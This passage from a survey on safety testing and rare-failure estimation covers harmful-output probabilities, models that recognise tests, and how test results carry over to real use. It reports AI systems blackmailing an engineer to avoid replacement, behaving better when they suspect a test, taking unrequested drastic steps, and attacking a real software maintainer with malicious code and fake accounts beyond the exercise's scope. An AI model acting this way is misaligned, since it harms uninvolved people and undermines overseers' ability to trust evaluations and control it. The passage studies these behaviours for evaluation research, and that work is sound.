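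A proposal tuned to one definition of harm can also give inaccurate estimates if the definition later widens. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produced a toxic one, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method became 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted.

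Their alternative is a form of multilevel splitting. It copies half-written replies that seem likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others and adjusts the replies' weights. The original model writes all the text, so the samples remain usable if the definition of harmful changes. Three of the four versions tested were within about 2% after such a change.

### Rewording the same request

An accurate $f(x)$ for one prompt may be a poor guide to its value for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording.

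The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so they checked the result with ordinary sampling. They sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. The effect is therefore real, and a tester needs to try many wordings of a request as well as sample many replies to each.

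Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk from new prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded prompts and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so almost every request had rewordings in both parts. The result therefore shows only that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any $\tau$ above the highest chance in the test. To estimate probabilities for higher values of $\tau$, the tester needs an extrapolation like the one Jones and colleagues use. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

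### Extrapolating or searching for failures

A tester could instead optimise prompts until one produces a bad output. Jones and colleagues point out that this can overstate or understate the risk. An optimiser may find a prompt so strange that nobody would send it, or miss a common failure because it searched the wrong kind of prompt or stopped too early. For example, a string of odd symbols that produces a harmful reply 90% of the time but turns up once in $10^{15}$ prompts would cause almost no harm in ordinary use. A plain question that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 times would cause about 100 of them a day if people asked it a million times a day.

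Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier compared searching with extrapolation in a simpler setting. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. They estimated how often a random prompt would lead to a particular token, using tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against about 4 billion random prompts.

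"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, then weights the results to correct for that search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on random prompts and estimates how often that activity would lead to the token. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, the models had at most four layers and the prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, so the ranking may not hold for large models and real conversations.

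Wu and Hilton give a case in which searching would fail. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible. Estimating the probability of that output is still easy, because all outputs are about equally likely. A language model could similarly have a failure that is hard to trigger deliberately but whose probability can be estimated from the model's internal workings.

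The follow-up *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's best activation method tends to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu developed a more accurate activation method, but found that the older one could still score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A tester checking for catastrophic failures might therefore reasonably prefer the older method.

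Extrapolation has a practical advantage when failures are dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum observe that importance sampling causes many failures during the test by design, and these could do real damage if the system can act in the world. Extrapolation can instead use prompts on which the system only came close to failing.

Forecasting can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

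A failure's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection once someone is looking for it, as with the ring attack on KataGo. Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover attackers who draw prompts from a fixed distribution, but not those who learn from each refusal.

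## Severe scenarios that models recognise as tests

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the scenario itself can reveal that it is a test. A truck's planning software doesn't have this problem, since it responds to a given set of sensor readings in the same way whether the road is real or simulated. Severe scenarios are especially likely to reveal the test. For example, a model in real use would rarely receive proof of an engineer's affair just before that engineer is due to replace it, so a capable model that does receive it has good reason to suspect a test. If the model then changes its behaviour, the tester measures the failure probability in tests, $f_{\text{test}}(x)$, instead of the failure probability in real use, $f_{\text{real}}(x)$.

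### Spotting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it may not change what the model does. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests separately from what it wrote in its reasoning. Another copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or as real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A second monitor looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about the oversight process.

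| Measure | Real conversations | Capability tests | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | At least 98.9% | At least 98.9% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | None found | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | At least 0.84% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

A model that behaved well only when this detector flagged a test would pass nearly every test but lack that restraint in about 95% of real conversations.

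However, the detector's results have little to do with severity. The capability tests included a public mathematics competition, which is not a severe scenario, and the detector identified those transcripts just as reliably. Its reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real conversations involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

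Severity may matter more for the other two measures, which were far higher in alignment tests than in capability tests. But the two kinds of test also differ in subject, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to severity. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to GPT-5.2, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against treating the ability to sort transcripts as self-knowledge. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, the detector judged a finished transcript because someone asked it to, which doesn't show that the model recognised the test while working. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation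 Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore treat unprompted statements as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted detection as probably closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 in alignment tests, unprompted statements give about 1% to 27% and prompted detection gives 99%.

Neither bound shows whether awareness changes behaviour. OpenAI's monitors flagged awareness as affecting decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but they relied on the model's own account of its reasoning. Changing how much reason the model has to believe it is being tested, and then measuring its behaviour, would give stronger evidence.

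### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, from June 2025, uses a well-known and deliberately severe scenario in which a model has access to email at a fictional company. Willison's blog post of the same name quotes an earlier description of the set-up, in which the emails imply that another system will soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this information, but it can threaten to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancels the replacement. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found blackmail by other developers' models as well as its own.

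In one variation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before acting. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test.

If those statements reflect what drove the behaviour, the measured rate depends heavily on how often the model suspects a test. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which it does. The tester then measures

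$$m = a\, f_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\, f_{\text{real}}.$$

With $f_{\text{test}} = 6.5\%$ and $f_{\text{real}} = 55.1\%$, the measured blackmail rate is about 50% for a model that suspects a test in 10% of runs and about 11% for one that suspects a test in 90% of runs. A new version with the same tendencies that is better at spotting tests could therefore look more than four times safer.

The model's conclusion about whether a scenario was real may not have caused the difference between the two percentages. Anthropic grouped the runs by that conclusion rather than assigning them at random, so something else that varied between runs could have influenced both the conclusion and the action. The model may also have recognised the test in some runs where it stated that the scenario was real.

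Anthropic said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Summerfield and colleagues note an admission in the study's supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal, put the model under strong pressure and encouraged blackmail in other ways. The percentages measure how often models chose blackmail when they had little else to try, not how often they would choose it over a legitimate alternative, such as appealing to a manager who might listen.

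### What contrived scenarios can show

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that such scenarios support only weak conclusions about a model's *propensity*, its tendency to do something without being told to. The blackmail scenario shows that models can behave harmfully, but not whether they would in a less contrived setting. The researchers compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how the actor behaves off stage.

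They also want control conditions. In many scenarios, testers give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. A tester could present the same conflict as a choice between two desserts. If the model followed the wrong goal just as often in that version, the alarming result would be due more to the cover story than to any special tendency to resist control.

Severe scenarios can reveal some dangerous behaviour that is too rare to see any other way, which is why OpenAI still runs adversarial tests alongside deployment simulation. UK AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A tester who waited for it to misbehave in ordinary work might see nothing until an attempt succeeded. The institute therefore wants methods that search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

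Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but argue that one striking result could be due to chance. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. They also oppose lowering the standard of evidence even when the possible harm is great, because a lower standard invites confirmation bias.

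Each side is right about a different quantity, since a severe scenario can help estimate $f(x)$ but not $P(x)$. If the 55.1% blackmail rate were accurate and a comparable situation arose once in 100 million conversations, blackmail would occur about once in 180 million. If the situation arose once in 100,000 conversations, blackmail would occur about once in 180,000. The experiment is equally consistent with both frequencies, and evaluation awareness makes even the 55.1% uncertain.

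Some evidence supports the concern about contrived scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Much of the original sabotage apparently depended on how the testers built the scenarios, so the original rate shouldn't be read as a forecast. Sabotage could still occur in some rarer situation.

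### Making automated audits more realistic

Developers now generate many severe scenarios automatically. In the auditing tool Petri, an *auditor* model receives a short instruction describing what to test, invents a scenario, and plays the users and tools that the *target* model interacts with. The target often has reason to suspect a test. Earlier research cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues found that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits, and that models rated Petri's coding audits less realistic than matching real transcripts 95% of the time.

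Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two remedies. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts four versions of its next move at every turn. A copy of the target model criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy keeps the more convincing of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts compete in a knockout, and the winner becomes the auditor's next move.

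The other remedy, called DISH, applies only to coding. It places the target model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between them. The target then sees the tool's genuine instructions, tool definitions and reminders, while the auditor still controls what happens.

To measure realism, they showed a copy of the target one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the copy picks the audit, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The table gives the rate for basic audits, then for improved ones. The critique refinement results come from 149 test instructions, and the DISH results come from 12 coding instructions and 12 rewordings of them.

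| Target model | Critique refinement | DISH, coding tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | 9% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in this comparison | 1% to 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | 2% to 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | 0.1% to 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | 1% to 3% |

Every rate is still far below 50%. Even in the best result in the table, Sonnet 4.6 picked out the real transcript about three times in four. The DISH gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods in coding tests gave the highest rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

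The win rate may also overstate the benefit of critique refinement, because copies of the same model chose the moves and judged the finished transcript. The auditor could have learned to satisfy that judge without making the scenario more convincing to the model being tested. Some independent evidence does support critique refinement, since other models found fewer unprompted statements of suspicion in the refined audits. DISH alone did not reduce such statements.

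An unrealistic simulation lets models recognise an audit even when the task is harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated clues in the environment from clues in the task, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same approach. They started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared the results with the original transcripts. With either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Making the scenarios milder would therefore not, on its own, stop models from recognising the test.

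### What realism costs

Making an audit more realistic may stop it from testing what the tester intended. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's audits scored 0.88 for following the original instruction before refinement and 0.73 afterwards. Scores for the other three models fell modestly.

Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the larger loss to the use of GPT-5.5 as critic. They replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with about 9% of GPT-5.5's. An auditor can make a request to help with sabotage look more like ordinary use by removing the sabotage. But this kind of drift from the instructions doesn't explain all of the gain in realism, because realism also improved in audits that followed their instructions closely.

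Refinement also changed the kinds of misbehaviour the audits found. The basic audits often made a harmful purpose explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along more often, in many cases after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell. Much of its earlier score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The basic audits had provoked these steps by combining documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to, a combination that never occurred in the realistic audits. More realism can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, depending on which situations disappear and which replace them.

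Refinement takes a lot of computing, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount to make more attempts. They allowed the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back to try other approaches. Each audit typically produced eight separate attempts with Sonnet 4.6, nine with Opus 4.8 and five with GPT-5.5.

For all three models, the worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audit but was far less realistic. Choosing the most realistic attempt didn't help much either. For Sonnet 4.6, that attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for the refined audits of the same instructions. For the other two models, it was not clearly better than a basic audit. The attempts were three to five times as long as basic audits, which may have made them easier to recognise as tests.

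The comparison used the worst of eight attempts, which will usually look worse than a single typical audit. This is not a problem when a tester is looking for faults, and Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend extra attempts for that purpose because current models rarely appear to game their tests. They prefer refinement when a tester fears that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

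### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 UK AISI encountered an unplanned severe scenario while testing whether models could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

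During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They started from a summary taken just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, which a model uses to continue a long task once its working memory is full. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue without internet access, while another program invented every tool response. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

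The additions changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 89%. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

An explicit order not to attack worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). That rate is still alarming under a direct prohibition.

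Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Occasionally it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons Järviniemi and colleagues found were for believing the maintainer was simulated, and so for carrying on. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task, but knew too little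 about the model's training to confirm the cause.

The replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis for this reason. They think the problem is small for Mythos 5, and a separate incident supports this view. Anthropic found that the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

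A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore bias the result in either direction. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less in runs where it stated that it was being tested. Mythos 5 justified an attack on the grounds that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish *simulation awareness*, which may make a model more reckless because it concludes nobody will get hurt, from awareness of an alignment test, which may make it more careful because it concludes someone is checking.

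Models' suspicion that they are being tested complicates the results from eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may be lower on a real network. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but this was much more common in the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the newer models' improvement is genuine. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

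The formula for $m$ gives how often a model would have to recognise the test for awareness alone to explain a low attack rate. Suppose Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60% of the runs where it didn't recognise the test, and never attacked when it did. It would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. That is a demanding requirement, so some real improvement seems likely. But it isn't impossible, since the GPT-5.2 detector recognised at least 98.9% of traditional tests. Reading a model's written reasoning can't settle the question if the model often recognises tests without mentioning it.

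Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

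## What a test result says about real use

Suppose a system behaves in tests as it would in use, so that $f$ is the same in both. What a pass or a failure implies about real use then depends on how the tester chose the situations. In the table below, $n$ is the number of tests, and a pass means none of them failed. $S$ is the largest ratio, over all situations, of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in the test.

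| Test | After a pass | After a failure | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conditions, drawn from $P$ | Failure probability in use is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence | The share of failures estimates the failure probability in use | $P$ is right, the tests are independent, and the tester recognises every failure |
| Severe mix covering every kind of situation | Failure probability in use is below about $3S/n$, with 95% confidence | Weighted results estimate the failure probability in use | The same conditions, and the tester knows how common each kind of situation is in use and in the test |
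| Extreme situations only | No useful bound | The system has a weakness of unknown importance | The situations can occur. A pass means more only if coping with extreme situations implies coping with easier ones |
| Worst case within an uncertainty set | The system is acceptable under every distribution in the set | At least one distribution in the set would be unacceptable, though perhaps not the real one | The set contains the real distribution, and the calculation finds the true worst case |
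| Search for any failure | This search found nothing with this much effort | At least one situation can defeat the system | The situation found can occur |

### Carrying a bound from test to use

The $3/n$ in the first row is the zero-failure bound for naturalistic testing. To extend it to a severe test, let $Q$ be the test distribution and $p_Q$ the failure probability under it. The failure probability in use is

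$$p = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, Q(x) f(x) \le S \sum_x Q(x) f(x) = S\, p_Q, \qquad S = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The inequality holds because the density ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ between $P$ and the test distribution $Q$ is never larger than $S$.

If the tester spreads $n$ tests equally over the three classes in the running example, ordinary situations make up 99% of use but only a third of the tests. The ratio of use share to test share is 2.97 for ordinary situations, 0.0297 for hard ones and 0.0003 for extreme ones, so the largest ratio is $S = 2.97$. If all $n$ tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use is $2.97 \times 3/n$, or about $8.9/n$.

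This bound is three times weaker than the one from the same number of tests drawn from $P$, even though the test was much harder. Without an assumption that extreme situations are harder than ordinary ones, the bound must also hold for a system that fails only in ordinary situations. Only a third of the tests could have exposed such a system, and passing the others, in hard and extreme situations, does not improve the bound.

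A good system is also much less likely to pass the severe test. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 passes without a failure on tests drawn from $P$, or 8,900 on tests drawn from the equal mix. The example system fails 3.09 times in 100,000 under $P$, well within that limit, and has a 91% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It fails 6.7% of tests from the equal mix, so its chance of passing even 100 of those in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

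If the tester runs only extreme situations, $Q(x)$ is zero for the other two classes and the ratio has no upper limit. Even a million passes would be consistent with a system that fails in every ordinary situation. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If all the harmful replies come from a kind of prompt that is rare in the test and common in use, a clean test result puts no limit on harm in use. The tester needs some assumption that links the two distributions.

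Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within each set were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the sets do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

When the test produces failures, a similar calculation shows that the failure probability in use is at least $p_Q$ times the smallest ratio, which is 0.0003 in the equal mix. Ignoring sampling error, a failure rate of 6.7% in that mix means that the failure probability in use is between 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 5. We can therefore reject a claim of 1 in 100,000, but not a claim of 1 in 1,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, would class the second claim as unresolved, which it says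 is "not synonymous with safe".

The range is so wide because it doesn't account for which class each failure came from. A tester who recorded the classes could weight the failures, as in importance sampling, and estimate a failure rate of 3.09 in 100,000.

### When the frequencies are uncertain

The ratio $S$ depends on $P$, which the tester may know only roughly. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how much this matters for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A demand is an event that requires the system to act, and demands fall into classes. Class $i$ has a share $p_i$ of demands in use and receives $n_i$ tests, none of which fails. Let $q_i$ be the unknown failure probability in that class. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the passes limit these probabilities to values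 that satisfy, approximately,

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The failure probability in use is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. To find its largest possible value, one can treat the limit as a budget and spend all of it on the class that adds most to the total for each unit spent. That is the class with the largest $p_i/n_i$, so the bound is

$$\max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

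If the shares in the test match those in real use, this is the ordinary zero-failure bound. Otherwise, the bound is $S$ times as large, as if only $n/S$ tests had been run.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which a system passes 3,000 tests, divided among five classes of demand in proportion to their expected shares. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.1%. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six tests. If its real share could be 10 percentage points higher, it might make up 10.2% of demands, or 51 times the expected share. The formula gives a bound of 5.1%, as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests counted. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six passes cannot rule out a 39% failure probability in that class.

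Another 300 tests of the rarest class would lower the bound to about 2.3 times its original value. It would stay above the original because other classes might also be more common than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in total, would keep the bound at 1 in 1,000 even if a class's expected share were wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The extra tests make the test more severe than expected use, but the tester adds them because the class frequencies are uncertain, and the tester can calculate how many are needed.

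Allowing for smaller uncertainties takes far fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest giving every rare class at least five tests. With 50 such classes, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. However, five tests out of 4,600 are enough to keep the bound valid only if the class makes up no more than about 0.11% of use.

They also warn against an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which adds up $p_i^2/n_i$ over all the classes instead of taking the worst one. In the five-class example it gives a bound of 0.2%, but the correct bound is 4.0%. A tester who used it would think the system about 19 times safer than the tests can show.

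Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because people use one model for so many tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its reliability could be anywhere between these figures, depending on the mix of questions. If a developer knew each set's share of use to within 10 percentage points, the average score would be uncertain by about 3.6 points either way. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes using usage logs to estimate each share as a range, which narrows as the logs grow, and carrying that range through to the final claim.

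### Passing a harder test

Many people would expect a system that passes a harder test to pass an easier one. Certifiers rely on this expectation when they accept a system because it is "stress-tested". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies this concept and several like it. If the expectation is correct, a severe test can provide far more evidence than the ratio bound allows.

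Kaur's analysis shows how much more. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an unsafe system fails the test and $q_0$ the chance that a safe one does. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If an attempt to provoke failures succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single pass divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If randomly chosen prompts cause failures 1 time in 1,000 in an unsafe system and 1 time in 2,000 in a safe one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 passes. But if the attempt also succeeds against 90% of safe systems, a pass provides no evidence. A more severe test is therefore useful only if it helps distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur, whose percentages are illustrative, recommends measuring $q_1$ on a system known to be unsafe, which developers seldom report doing.

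The truck experiment depends on a similar expectation. Warner and colleagues set the simulated sensor errors to the limit allowed by a specification instead of measuring a real sensor, and argued that any sensor meeting the specification would make the truck at least as safe as it was in the simulation. This avoids an expensive measurement, and a pass should carry over to any sensor that meets the specification. A collision in the simulation does not show that the truck would also collide with a better sensor.

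The argument works if shrinking the errors in a safe run never makes the truck fail, and if the real errors are a shrunken version of the simulated ones. One can then imagine drawing the simulated errors first and shrinking them to get the real ones. Every safe run stays safe, so the truck is no more likely to fail in real use than in simulation.

Real sensors may not meet the second condition. Warner and colleagues modeled sensor error with a symmetric bell curve, although they acknowledge that real errors have complex, skewed distributions. The collisions required errors to the left, so a sensor that usually errs left could cause more collisions than the simulated one, even if its typical error is smaller.

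Another problem is that the simulation draws a new error at each time step, so it rarely produces persistent errors. Suppose that a real sensor always places a car 2 metres too far ahead when it is 50 metres away, and that 2 metres is one standard deviation in the simulation. The simulation would produce ten consecutive errors at least that large in the same direction only about once in 100 million sequences. A planner that averages successive readings would cancel much of the random error but none of the constant error. The specification would have to limit persistent errors as well as the size of each error.

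One of Warner and colleagues' results also shows that difficulty need not increase steadily along a scale. They reused the errors that adaptive stress testing had learned to produce, but made the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or 5 metres shorter. Both changes raised the collision rate from 94.6% to 100%. If a longer distance always made the manoeuvre easier, or always harder, the two changes should have had opposite effects. The errors were chosen to cause collisions, so the result may not apply to ordinary errors.

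Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, found a clearer exception. They simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, and pushed it repeatedly as it walked. With one controller, when the robot was moving at 0.2 metres per second and slowing down, it stayed upright after a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10. A tester who tried only the stronger push would have wrongly assumed that the weaker one was safe. They say such cases are rare with the two controllers they tested, which were among the best available.

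A system can pass a test that causes failures more often and still fail one that causes them less often. Weng and colleagues also tested a simulated driver that could brake and change lanes behind a hostile lead car. A lead car controlled by a neural network caused collisions in 40.7% of runs, compared with 16.4% for one that followed a simpler rule. But in 7% of the starting conditions, the driver was safe against the neural network and unsafe against the simpler rule. In one of them, the car controlled by the neural network cut in and braked so early that the driver had time to stop, while the car following the simpler rule waited longer and caused a crash.

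They therefore define aggressiveness by where the system is safe. Let $\Phi_A$ be a set of starting conditions from which the system almost always stays safe under test $A$, with at most a small probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving the set, and let $\Phi_B$ be the same for test $B$. Test $A$ is more aggressive than test $B$ if

$$\Phi_A \subset \Phi_B,$$

meaning that every condition that is safe under $A$ is also safe under $B$, and $B$ has other safe conditions besides. By this definition, passing the more aggressive test does imply passing the milder one. Many pairs of tests have no order at all, including the neural network and the simpler rule.

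However, the order can change from one system to another, so the tester has to run the milder test too to confirm it for a new system. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 99.99% confidence, this takes 917 passes in a row by the zero-failure formula, and inferring one result from the other no longer saves any testing. A tester could establish the order on earlier systems and assume that it holds for the next one, but Cassie's fall at 10 newtons shows how that assumption could fail.

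### If every system were equally likely

Weng and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to undermine failure search. Suppose that two testers choose from the same set of tests but run them in different orders, $A$ and $B$. If $g_m$ is a particular sequence of results from the first $m$ tests, then

$$\sum_f \Pr(g_m \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f \Pr(g_m \mid f, m, B),$$

where the sum covers every possible system $f$. Averaged over all systems, no order finds failures faster than any other. Trying the most dangerous situations first is no better than choosing at random.

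For example, if a system can either pass or fail in each of four situations, there are 16 possible systems. Whichever situation the tester tries first, 8 of the 16 fail. If the system being tested passes, 8 possibilities remain, and 4 of them fail the next test, whichever situation it uses.

The theorem depends on treating every possible system as equally likely. In the small example, a system that has passed three tests still has a 50% chance of failing the fourth, so passing gives no information about untested situations. If that were true of real systems, naturalistic testing would also be informative only about the situations it included.

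Real systems do not behave this way. The truck planner passed 2,000 random tests in a row, which would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{602}$ if each test had an even chance of failure. The two searches could still find collisions because the planner responds to similar errors in similar ways.

Weng and colleagues do not count successful searches as counterexamples, because choosing a particular program to test breaks the condition that every system is equally likely. They accept that the condition cannot hold throughout their own driving example, since engines, steering and traffic rules limit what a car can do. They suggest that it may still hold in some situations a complex robot meets, but give no example.

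The theorem shows that a search is fast only because the tester knows something about the system, and that knowledge may not apply to another system. Weng and colleagues found that one controller for Cassie was especially vulnerable to pushes from behind on the left, and another to pushes from a different direction. A search order that quickly makes one controller fall would therefore be a poor choice for the other.

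### Worst-case beliefs

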